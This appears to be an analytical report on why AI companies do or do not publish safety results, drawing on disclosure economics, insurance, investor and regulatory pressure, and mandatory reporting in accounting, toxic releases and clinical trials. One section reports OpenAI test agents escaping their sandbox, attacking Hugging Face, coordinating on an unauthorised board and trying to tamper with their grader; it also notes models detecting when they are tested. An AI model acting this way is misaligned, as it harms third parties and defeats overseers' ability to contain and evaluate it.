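A company could also comply with the duty to test by running weak tests. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. AI tests are often inconclusive, as Anthropic admitted about its own biological tests. A duty to test is therefore more effective if it also specifies which tests to run and what would count as a clear result.

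### Do people read silence sceptically enough?

All of these models assume that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption with a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act with or without it. The researchers also asked senders how they expected receivers to act, and asked receivers what they believed, to check whether senders withheld information by mistake or because they correctly expected to get away with it.

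Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling stopped partway. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who withheld information were therefore mostly responding sensibly to how receivers behaved.

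Sceptical buyers can't force full disclosure by themselves, because trusting buyers keep silence profitable for the worst companies. In the worked example where every company has a score and publishing is free, suppose that trusting buyers treat a silent company as average and offer it 50, while sceptical buyers offer the true average of the silent group. If a company's price is the average of all buyers' offers and the trusting share is *s*, companies scoring below 100*s*/(1 + *s*) stay silent. That threshold is 17 when 20% of buyers are trusting and 33 when 50% are.

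AI customers will probably get less feedback than participants did in the laboratory. A receiver who guesses wrong in an experiment can learn the truth moments later and adjust, but a customer who buys a model without a system card may never learn what the company left out. Nobody would want to learn about rare and severe dangers through repeated experience. However, big customers can employ specialists, who may be better than experimental participants at judging what a company's silence means.

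A column on VoxEU, an economics policy site, concluded from this line of research that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". Scorecards can do some of this. The White House study gives companies zeros for silence, much as Grossman's buyers assume the worst about an unlabelled box. The zeros work better as an incentive to publish than as a measure of conduct, because a company with a decent programme can raise its score just by describing it.

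### How well the assumptions fit AI

The buyers in Grossman's example care how many apples there are because they get the apples they pay for. A business that buys an AI model to write software also cares whether the model deletes files or leaks data, and should pay more for evidence that it doesn't. But it gains very little from evidence that the model won't help a stranger make a pathogen, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

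This considerably weakens the incentive to publish. Suppose each extra point of safety raises the price by only a quarter of a point. A company at the threshold then gets *T*/4 − *c* if it publishes and *T*/8 if it doesn't, so the threshold is 8*c*. At a cost of 5, every company below 40 now stays silent, which previously took a cost of 20. At a cost of 12.5, no company publishes. Companies should therefore be more willing to publish information about what their customers notice in use than about what matters mainly to everyone else. Insurers or governments could change the incentive by making companies bear more of the wider risk.

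Publishing also fails to separate good companies from bad ones when outsiders can't verify the claims, because a bad company can publish the same claim as a good one. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check cheaply, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is undefined. "Our model is safe" resembles the doctor's claim, while "the model refused 940 of these 1,000 requests" is closer to the diamond's weight, provided that an outsider can see the requests and run them again. AI companies seldom give enough detail for that, according to the 2025 transparency index.

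Grossman argued that a warranty can reveal quality that buyers can't verify. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see when it breaks down, so they suspect a car whose seller offers less than full cover against breakdowns. An AI company could likewise offer to pay whenever its model deletes a customer's files, and refusing to do so would give customers reason to doubt the model. Warranties work less well for the worst dangers, because the damage could exceed anything a company is able to pay and the victims may not be customers. Grossman also assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, but the chance that someone misuses a model also depends on its users.

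Whether publication helps rivals depends on what the company publishes. Smith's slides describe research on how competitors respond to one another's news. Companies have good reason to announce good news that discourages competitors, such as evidence of a technical advance the competitors lack. They tend to withhold good news that encourages competitors, such as evidence of strong demand for a product that both sell. A low rate of harmful answers would probably discourage competitors, but the training method behind it could help them catch up. A company might therefore publish the rate and withhold the method, even though an outsider may need to know something about the method to judge whether the rate will hold up in ordinary use.

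The same test result can also be good news for investors and bad news for regulators. A very high score on a test of hacking ability shows that a model is both powerful and dangerous. Smith mentions a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which an outsider may take an action that harms the company, and is more likely to do so after good news. In some cases, the company then discloses only moderate results. An AI company in that position might publish its moderate capability results and withhold the highest ones. Readers who assumed that the unpublished results were poor would be mistaken.

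Attackers are a more serious concern than rivals, because the harm from helping them would fall on the public. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help anyone who wants to get past them. But publishing such a list is probably most dangerous for the least safe models, because more attacks work on them. Readers therefore have little reason to be less sceptical when a company calls its results too dangerous to publish. The company could usually publish how many attacks it tried and how many succeeded, without the prompts, at much lower risk. Readers can infer less from a company's silence about its defences against theft, since even the best-protected companies have reason to keep those secret.

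Smith cites evidence from earnings forecasts that managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain. In those models, managers care only about the company's short-term price. Real managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear that investors will sue them for saying nothing. These motives make Anthropic's admission about its biological tests easier to understand. The admission made the company's account less reassuring at the time, but it may have made its later claims more believable.

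A legal duty to publish would give companies another reason to do so, but some might still stay silent. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that companies under such a duty weigh the penalty for breaking it against the cost of complying. In the worked example with a disclosure cost of 20, suppose the regulator catches one in three silent companies and fines each of those 30. The expected penalty is 10, which lowers the threshold from 40 to 20. To get every company to publish, the regulator would have to double the fine or catch two in three.

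## What pressures bring an AI company to commit?

In the earlier example with a disclosure cost of 20, a company that promised to publish every result ended up 8 points worse off on average than one that decided after each test. Someone therefore has to reward the promise by at least 8 points or penalize refusal by as much. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that Miles Brundage, who once worked on policy at OpenAI and now promotes outside audits, thinks business customers, insurers, investors and regulators could do this. Employees and rival companies can also apply pressure.

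### Large customers and public buyers

A large customer can refuse to buy a model until the company supplies an audit or a fuller system card. This threat is strongest against a company that depends on a few big customers. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's $4.6 billion revenue in 2025, an average of about half a billion dollars each, and that neither had a long-term contract.

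There is little public evidence that any customer has used this power to win a safety commitment. One likely reason is that customers bargain over their own losses rather than dangers that fall mainly on other people.

Governments buy on behalf of the people who would suffer the wider harm, so a procurement rule could in principle require a full safety report for every model an agency uses. But a government also has its own plans for the models, and it can penalize a company for keeping its principles as well as for lacking them. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei counts Anthropic's clash with the US Department of War among the choices that hurt the company.

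### Insurers

An insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. Underwriters already ask for model cards and evaluation results, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), and a company's answers may become part of the policy. The insurer could then deny a claim if an answer was false, which gives the company a reason to answer accurately. Insurers often run simulations to see how likely a model is to make errors. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, calls this a de facto audit.

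Insurance cover is so far too small to matter much to the biggest AI companies. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. That is less than 0.05% of the $112.4 billion in cash that Anthropic held at the end of June 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A start-up with little cash has more to gain from being insurable.

Insurers can't easily offer more, because many claims might arrive at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the clients depend on one AI model and only a fault in that model can cause the loss, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 claims, totaling $1 billion. The average loss is the same, but one bad year could ruin the insurer. AI Central's *The coverage gap*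 quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but worries about correlated losses.

Many insurers are therefore preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer that excludes a risk does not need to ask how well a policyholder manages it.

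Insurance policies that protect directors personally might have more influence. The investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny this cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the Accord. That would give directors a reason to fix reported problems, but it could also make them prefer that nobody write the problems down.

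### Investors before a share listing

A company about to sell shares has to persuade many new investors at once, and securities law requires it to describe the risks. Anthropic's public filing in late October 2026 devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In an earlier draft, Anthropic had conceded that its models' awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

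The listing led to more disclosure, but evidence that investors won a new commitment is harder to find. The draft gave no figure for safety spending and described the returns on it as unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Mowshowitz reads the public filing as keeping Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators but making any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

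The warnings didn't deter many buyers. Investors reportedly ordered six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, and the company listed at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The new shareholders also have little power to demand an audit by vote, because the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Investors may have had more effect on OpenAI, which had filed confidentially for a listing in June. By the end of September, Altman had signalled that the company would not list while safety risks were mounting.

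### Employees

In September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, so a company has good reason to listen when they object.

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI research done by AI could outrun human control. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing development, but they asked nothing of their employers, so the companies could endorse the letter without changing anything they did.

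Amodei describes how recruitment can put pressure on companies in an essay that Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but Amodei is describing his own strategy, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates may name the practice partly to impress Anthropic.

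Employees who speak up also risk their jobs. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would weaken employees' influence whichever account of the dismissals is right.

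### The threat of legislation

The threat of a law can change what companies do. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this for polluters. People who want a law must first spend time and money organising and lobbying for it. A company can forestall them by cutting pollution just enough that the law is no longer worth that effort to them.

For example, suppose a law requiring safety reports would be worth 100 to the public, and campaigners would have to spend 40 to win it. If companies voluntarily publish reports worth 60, the law would add only 40, which is no more than the campaign would spend. If the campaigners were weaker and had to spend 80 to win the law, companies would need to offer reports worth only 20.

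The three economists tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases more where the threat was greater. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether American industrial plants followed through on promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to do so if regulators watched them closely, and if the plants had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. A threat may therefore be better at getting companies to make promises than at getting them to keep them.

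The 2023 commitments fit this pattern. Nvidia announced its support for them on the same day that its chief scientist testified to a Senate subcommittee considering AI legislation, according to TodayHeadline's *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington’s Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*. Congress still had not passed a general law on frontier AI when Brundage spoke in January 2026, but this does not show whether the commitments were the reason.

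Companies can also head off a law by making it more expensive for campaigners to win. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes how the AI industry pressed in 2025 for a federal law to override state AI rules, and how Meta and others set up political funds to back candidates. In the example, such efforts would raise the campaigners' cost from 40 towards 80. Transformer doubted that such money decides elections.

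Governments can also act without new legislation. The US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026 and lifted them after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, according to a summary published alongside ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. This is the clearest case here of outside pressure leading to a specific concession. By contrast, Anthropic reportedly withheld a later model, Mythos 5.1, from Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on companies to cooperate.

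Amodei doesn't fit the model neatly, because he has asked for regulation. His critics suspect him of wanting rules that burden smaller rivals. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* connects this suspicion with the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A $10 million audit would be a minor expense for Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business. A company may also support one law to prevent a stricter one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

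### Rivals' pledges and conditional commitments

When one company makes a safety pledge, rivals that haven't made one can look worse, because customers and recruits can compare them. A careless rival creates pressure to do less. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

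A company sometimes benefits from publishing its safety results only if its rival does too. Suppose that when both companies publish, the public trusts the industry more and both gain. If only one publishes, it is worse off, and its rival uses the bad results in sales pitches.

| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

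If A expects B to publish, A should publish too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If A expects B to stay silent, A should also stay silent, because it gets 2 instead of 0. Both companies would be better off if both published, but each could stay silent indefinitely because it doubts that the other will publish. With these numbers, A should publish only if it thinks the chance that B will publish is above two-thirds.

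A conditional commitment, which takes effect only once enough rivals have made the same promise, removes the need for that confidence. If A and B both sign, both publish and get 4. If B doesn't sign, A doesn't have to publish and still gets 2. Signing therefore can't leave A worse off than it was before.

Enforcement would matter more if a company could earn 5 by staying silent while its rival published. Each company would then be tempted to break the agreement after signing, so an outsider would have to check that both complied. Safety reports suit this kind of agreement better than a pause in training, which is much harder to verify. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a new model looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes.

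With more companies, it is harder to decide how many must join. If all six signatories of the Accord had to join, any one of them could block the agreement. If four were enough, the other two could stay out and perhaps win business from the rest. A usable promise might read: "We will publish a system card on the day of every release, starting 30 days after three other Accord signatories make this promise." Anthropic's position on slowing down is much less definite, since "the industry" could mean three companies or thirty.

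Competition law is another obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. An agreement to publish safety reports should be easier to defend because it doesn't limit what anyone makes.

### From the break-in to the first contracts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 of them escaped their isolated test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to tamper with the system grading their test, according to Holland & Knight. The first two dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

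| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible; two outside researchers begin a pilot review inside OpenAI |
| Late July | Employees publish their open letter |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announces his resignation and accuses the industry of "gambling with our lives" |
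| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown and promises embedded evaluators; Altman promises the same |
| Later in September | Anthropic names the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator |
| 29 September | Six executives sign the Accord |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors |

The timing best supports pressure from rivals. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026) reports that Altman answered Amodei on the same day and referred directly to his proposal. No other pressure in the sequence is linked so quickly and explicitly to a new promise. A rival's pledge evidently doesn't influence everyone equally, since Musk also replied that day but wrote only "Dario is right", according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

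OpenAI took another 65 days to announce its agreements, and they were narrower than Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to a researcher quoted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Anthropic's pledge may have led OpenAI to make a similar promise quickly, but it didn't determine the terms of the agreements.

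ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the Accord. California sued OpenAI over its safety record the same week, but OpenAI had already said in October that it was finalising contracts with assessors. The lawsuit therefore can't have started the process, though the prospect of one might have.

Amodei committed first, and his motives are harder to identify. He cited the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build AI. Coxon had resigned only four days earlier. A company would probably need longer than that to decide to give outsiders permanent access, so the resignation may have affected the date more than the decision. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) treats as a motive for seeking regulation. In June, Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*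 that political institutions were far too slow for AI.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, were working inside OpenAI on a pilot review from 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. That was 53 days before Altman's public promise, so OpenAI had already tried a limited version of the idea before its main rival committed to it.

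The attack also strengthened several pressures at once. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how public anger about data centres merged with new alarm about uncontrolled agents. A more alarmed public makes legislation easier to pass and gives staff and investors more reason to worry. Nobody can separate these effects from a single sequence of events. Insurers and customers barely appear in that sequence, but they negotiate in private, so their influence could easily be missing from the public record. Internal drafts showing when each company began work on its promise would be better evidence than the public dates.

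### Huang's case for leaving it to each company

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, doesn't think companies need to be pushed. In September, he argued that a company shouldn't release a product unless it is confident the product is safe. He said that "the market forces are already there" and that new laws are unnecessary, according to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*. He accepts outside evaluators, comparing them to financial auditors in The Tribune's *If you want safe AI make sure labs are in control*, and he also signed the Accord.

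Huang is right that companies can show restraint despite competition. OpenAI held back a new model in September after it did badly in safety tests. On 30 November, after selling its shares, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Delays like these make it harder for either company to claim that its rivals leave it no choice.

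But a rule against releasing unsafe products wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Huang's answer, in an interview reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, was that companies unable to contain their experiments would have to close, and he cited the civil and criminal liability they would face. That pressure depends on law as well as the market, and on someone finding out who caused the damage. In this case, the public learned from OpenAI whose agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

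## What did compulsory publication achieve in other industries?

Governments can order companies to publish information, whether or not customers, investors or employees ask for it. The United States requires this for the accounts of listed companies, the toxic chemicals that factories release, and the results of many clinical trials. These laws get information published, most clearly for drug trials. Researchers have found it harder to show that the information is accurate, or that publishing it changed how companies behave.

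### Company accounts

Companies that sell shares to the American public report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. The SEC's deadlines for annual and quarterly reports depend on a company's size. Companies must also file a current report, generally within four business days, when something happens that shareholders should know about.

| Report | Deadline | Outside check |
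|---|---|---|
| Annual (Form 10-K) | 60 days after the year ends for the largest companies, 75 or 90 for others | Audit |
| Quarterly (Form 10-Q) | 40 or 45 days after each of the first three quarters | Review by an independent accountant |
| Current (Form 8-K) | Generally four business days after the event | Usually none |

An audit is a stronger check than a review. An auditor gathers enough evidence to give an opinion on whether the accounts present the company fairly, while an accountant reviewing quarterly accounts states only whether he or she knows of any important corrections the accounts need. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) also explains that quarterly reports are comparable because companies prepare them under standard accounting rules and attach machine-readable tags to the figures. The chief executive and the finance chief must certify every annual and quarterly report,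 according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*.

The SEC took 35 years to reach this schedule. It introduced annual reports in 1935 and current reports in 1936, and required some companies to report quarterly sales from 1946 to 1953. From 1955 companies filed a short half-yearly statement of income, which the SEC replaced with the fuller quarterly report in 1970. In May 2026 it proposed letting companies return to half-yearly reports. Groups representing investment advisers and analysts warned that this would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*).

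The SEC also wants to relax one of the outside checks. Large companies must currently have an auditor attest to their internal controls, the procedures that keep their accounts accurate. Another proposal would exempt companies worth less than $2 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), and the SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would be below that threshold. The law firm expects final rules on the SEC's agenda in early 2027. If the SEC adopts this proposal, most listed companies won't need the kind of outside check on internal controls that six technology executives accepted for AI in the White House Accord.

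### What the 1964 law did for investors

Economists have tested the value of compulsory accounts by studying a law Congress passed in 1964. Companies listed on an exchange had been subject to disclosure rules since 1934. The 1964 law extended those rules to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange. This let researchers compare companies new to the rules with companies that had followed them for 30 years.

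Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, concluded that investors valued the disclosure rules. Shares in the over-the-counter companies most affected by the law returned about 3.5 percentage points more than wider market movements would explain in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply.

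This gain is more than the theory of unravelling predicts, because in that theory publication only moves money from bad companies to good ones. If share prices rose on average, disclosure probably had some other effect too. For example, managers may find it harder to waste shareholders' money when they have to publish accounts. The 3.5% may leave out earlier gains, though, because investors had known for some time that the law was coming.

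Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011), in *Who benefited from the disclosure mandates of the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments?*, dispute the finding. They studied over-the-counter companies that moved to the New York Stock Exchange. Before 1964, moving brought a company under the disclosure rules for the first time, whereas afterwards the rules generally applied to it already. If investors valued the rules, news of a move should have raised the share price more before the law than after it, but they found no statistical difference. They also found that most of the over-the-counter companies in the earlier studies gave investors financial information before the law required it.

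The two findings can be partly reconciled. The 3.5% gain is for the companies that the law affected most, and a law that changes little for most companies can still matter for the few that had not been disclosing. Share prices are also noisy, so finding no difference is weak evidence that there was none. Still, 3.5% is not a settled estimate of the value of compulsory disclosure. A law requiring system cards would probably also have most of its effect on companies that don't already publish them.

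Compulsory reports can also become too long to be useful. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, called an 80-page section on risks "crazy" and said that companies can obscure a great deal by disclosing too much, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What Trump's sheriff of Wall Street said in his address* (2026). The risk section in Anthropic's share filing that month was even longer. Companies write these sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have reason to list every risk but little reason to say which ones worry them most. However, Atkins wants fewer disclosure rules in general, and many large investors disagree with him about what counts as useless. He dismissed the SEC's abandoned climate reporting rules as a source of immaterial information, whereas their supporters considered climate risks critical to understanding a company.

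### Toxic releases

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public database in which American industrial plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. Congress created it in 1986, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it. In general, a plant must report if it has at least ten employees and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses 10,000 pounds in some other way, according to *Toxics Release Inventory* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that considers the programme seriously flawed. These thresholds depend on how much a plant handles rather than how much it releases, so a plant that processes 24,000 pounds of a chemical and lets half of it escape can stay out of the inventory.

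Supporters often call the programme a success because reported releases have fallen. In 2010 almost 21,000 facilities reported on about 650 chemicals, and total reported releases were 30% lower than in 2001, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*. Publication may have caused some of this decline, but releases also fall when factories close or cut production. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found bigger cuts where the threat of regulation was greater, so publication may have worked partly by making new rules more likely, even if few people looked up their local factory.

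A bigger problem is that the plants report their own figures, which are often estimates. The National Academies describe one way to check an estimate, which is to subtract everything that left the plant by a known route from everything that went in. Suppose a factory's records show that it bought 100,000 pounds of solvent and that 95,000 pounds left in its products. The missing 5,000 pounds presumably escaped. But if the factory actually bought 101,000 pounds, 6,000 escaped. A 1% error in the purchase records becomes a 20% error in the release, because the release is a small difference between two large numbers.

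*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations of the same chemicals measured by the EPA's own monitors. Plants had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always record similar reductions.

The mismatch doesn't prove that the plants lied, because a monitor picks up a chemical from every source nearby. If a plant emits half of the chemical in the local air and halves its emissions, the concentration falls by only a quarter. Traffic, wind and plants below the reporting threshold can also affect the reading. But these explanations become less convincing if concentrations hardly change in many places where plants report large cuts.

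De Marchi and Hamilton also used a check based on first digits. In many sets of measurements that range from very small to very large, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is close to:

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

In this pattern, called Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1, 8% with 5 and fewer than 5% with 9. If the monitored concentrations of a chemical follow a similar pattern, the amounts that plants report should too. If 200 of 1,000 reported amounts began with 5, instead of the expected 79 or so, some plants would probably be rounding or guessing. The test can reveal invented numbers, but it can't show whether the true releases were higher or lower than reported.

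### How the EPA checks the reports

The EPA does much of its checking from a desk. Its *TRI Data Quality* describes searches for plants that report the same quantities for more than two years, or whose figures differ significantly from those they gave to other EPA programmes. Staff also look for plants that handle a lot of a chemical that evaporates easily but report releasing little of it to the air, and they call the plants that report the largest releases or the largest changes since the previous year. Site visits to check accuracy were only occasional, and plants could refuse them, according to the EPA's *TRI Data Quality Reports*. A plant that understated its releases by a third every year, and gave the same figures to every EPA programme, could probably pass most of the desk checks.

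The EPA has also fined plants for not reporting at all. In the first five years it carried out more than 3,200 inspections and fined 683 facilities, at a time when a fine could reach $27,500 per violation per day. An enforcement campaign in Minnesota found many plants that had failed to report, but they tended to be smaller polluters, so adding them hardly changed the total. This suggests that missing reports had relatively little effect on the inventory's totals. Neither the fines nor the Minnesota campaign shows much about how accurate the filed reports were.

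Mistakes can also make pollution look worse than it is. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, looked into places where official data suggested that factories were releasing high levels of cancer-causing chemicals into the air. One of the most alarming hot spots, in Portland, turned out not to exist. The data had been on the EPA's website, yet it had led to no public outcry or enforcement action. If the hot spot had been real, publication alone would not have protected the people who lived there.

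### Clinical trial results

If a company publishes only the clinical trials that went well, doctors will overestimate its drug, just as Milgrom's customer overestimates a product when the salesman chooses which facts to disclose. Trials can also go unpublished for reasons other than bad motives. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* mentions a lack of staff or money to write up results, limited space in journals, and editors' reluctance to publish trials that ended early or had poor outcomes.

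In 2007 Congress required organisations that run certain clinical trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and post a summary of the results there. They must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post results within 12 months of the primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The primary completion date is roughly when researchers collect the last data needed to answer the trial's main question.

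Dye pointed out that a silent company may have nothing to report. Registration addresses this problem. Once a trial is registered with a completion date, outsiders know that results should exist and when they are due, so they can list any that are missing.

The law had a clear effect on the trials behind new psychiatric and neurological drugs. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials that companies used to win approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2005 and 2014, comparing 41 that the law covered with 101 that it did not.

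| | Before the law applied | After the law applied |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 65 of 101 (64%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Posted results on the website | 10 of 101 (10%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Trials without a positive result | 29 | 6 |
| Of these, never published | 10 | 0 |
| Of these, published with a misleading interpretation | 7 | 1 |

The earlier trials show how much selective publication can inflate the apparent success rate. Companies published all 72 positive trials accurately. If readers also took the seven misleading articles for successes, they would have counted 79 successes among 91 published trials, or 87%. The true rate was 72 out of 101, or 71%.

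The rise in posted results from 10% to 100% slightly overstates the law's effect, because the website did not accept results until 2008. Ethical standards were also changing. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, added a duty to register trials in 2008 and a duty to report results in 2013. The improvement in honest publication is encouraging but rests on only six trials without a positive result. If the law had made no difference, an improvement at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

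A likely reason the companies complied is that each was asking the FDA to approve a drug and wouldn't have wanted to break one of the regulator's rules while it waited for an answer. Fines can't explain it. The FDA could not enforce the reporting duty until a 2016 rule allowed it to issue fines, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. By then, companies had long since posted most of the results in the study, 32 of the 41 within 30 days of the drug's approval.

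### Trials that the law leaves out

ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law does not require most of them to post results. Exempt studies include those that only observe patients, those that test changes in behaviour, and phase 1 trials, the first small tests of a drug in people.

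Without a legal duty to publish, most clinical trial results can go unposted, as they did at British universities. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* tested a tool that finds overdue results on the American website. In October 2020, 1,468 of the universities' trials had no summary results there, about 90% of those that had finished more than 395 days earlier. The study counted only four of the 1,468 as violations of American law. When universities did post results, they took 981 days on average. World Health Organization guidelines recommend posting within a year, but universities could ignore them without penalty.

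This comparison exaggerates the law's effect, because universities differ from drug companies in other ways. A university may have no product waiting for approval and fewer staff to prepare the data, and it may have published the results in a journal instead. The count of four violations is also too low. In February 2020 a federal court extended the duty to trials from 2007 to 2017, but the tracking data did not yet include them.

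The tool made missing results easy to count, so a university could no longer assume that nobody would notice. A single count can't show whether this made universities post more results. A better test would be to publish the names of some randomly chosen universities a year before the others and compare how many overdue results each group posted in that year.

*FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* makes a different criticism, of the trials' methods. A company can run a badly designed trial and still post its results on time and in the correct format. Compulsory publication lets readers see what the researchers found, but not whether the trial could have detected a problem.

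### Which of these features AI reporting has

All three American systems have a standard format and a deadline, so those features can't explain why some parts worked better than others. The larger differences are in who checks the information and what a company loses if it doesn't comply.

| Feature | Listed companies | Toxic releases | Clinical trials | AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Standard forms and accounting rules | Standard form | Standard summary of results | Set contents for EU Model Reports; no common format for system cards |
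| Deadline | 40 to 90 days, or four business days after major events | Yearly | 12 months after primary completion | Before release under the EU Code; none in the 2023 White House text |
| Independent measurement | Annual audit | Some air monitors; occasional voluntary visits | FDA review of trials behind new drugs | Outside evaluators under the EU Code, with exemptions; private agreements elsewhere |
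| Penalty | SEC enforcement | Fines for failing to file, which the EPA has used | Fines possible under the 2016 rule | EU enforcement due from August 2026; none under the White House and Seoul texts |

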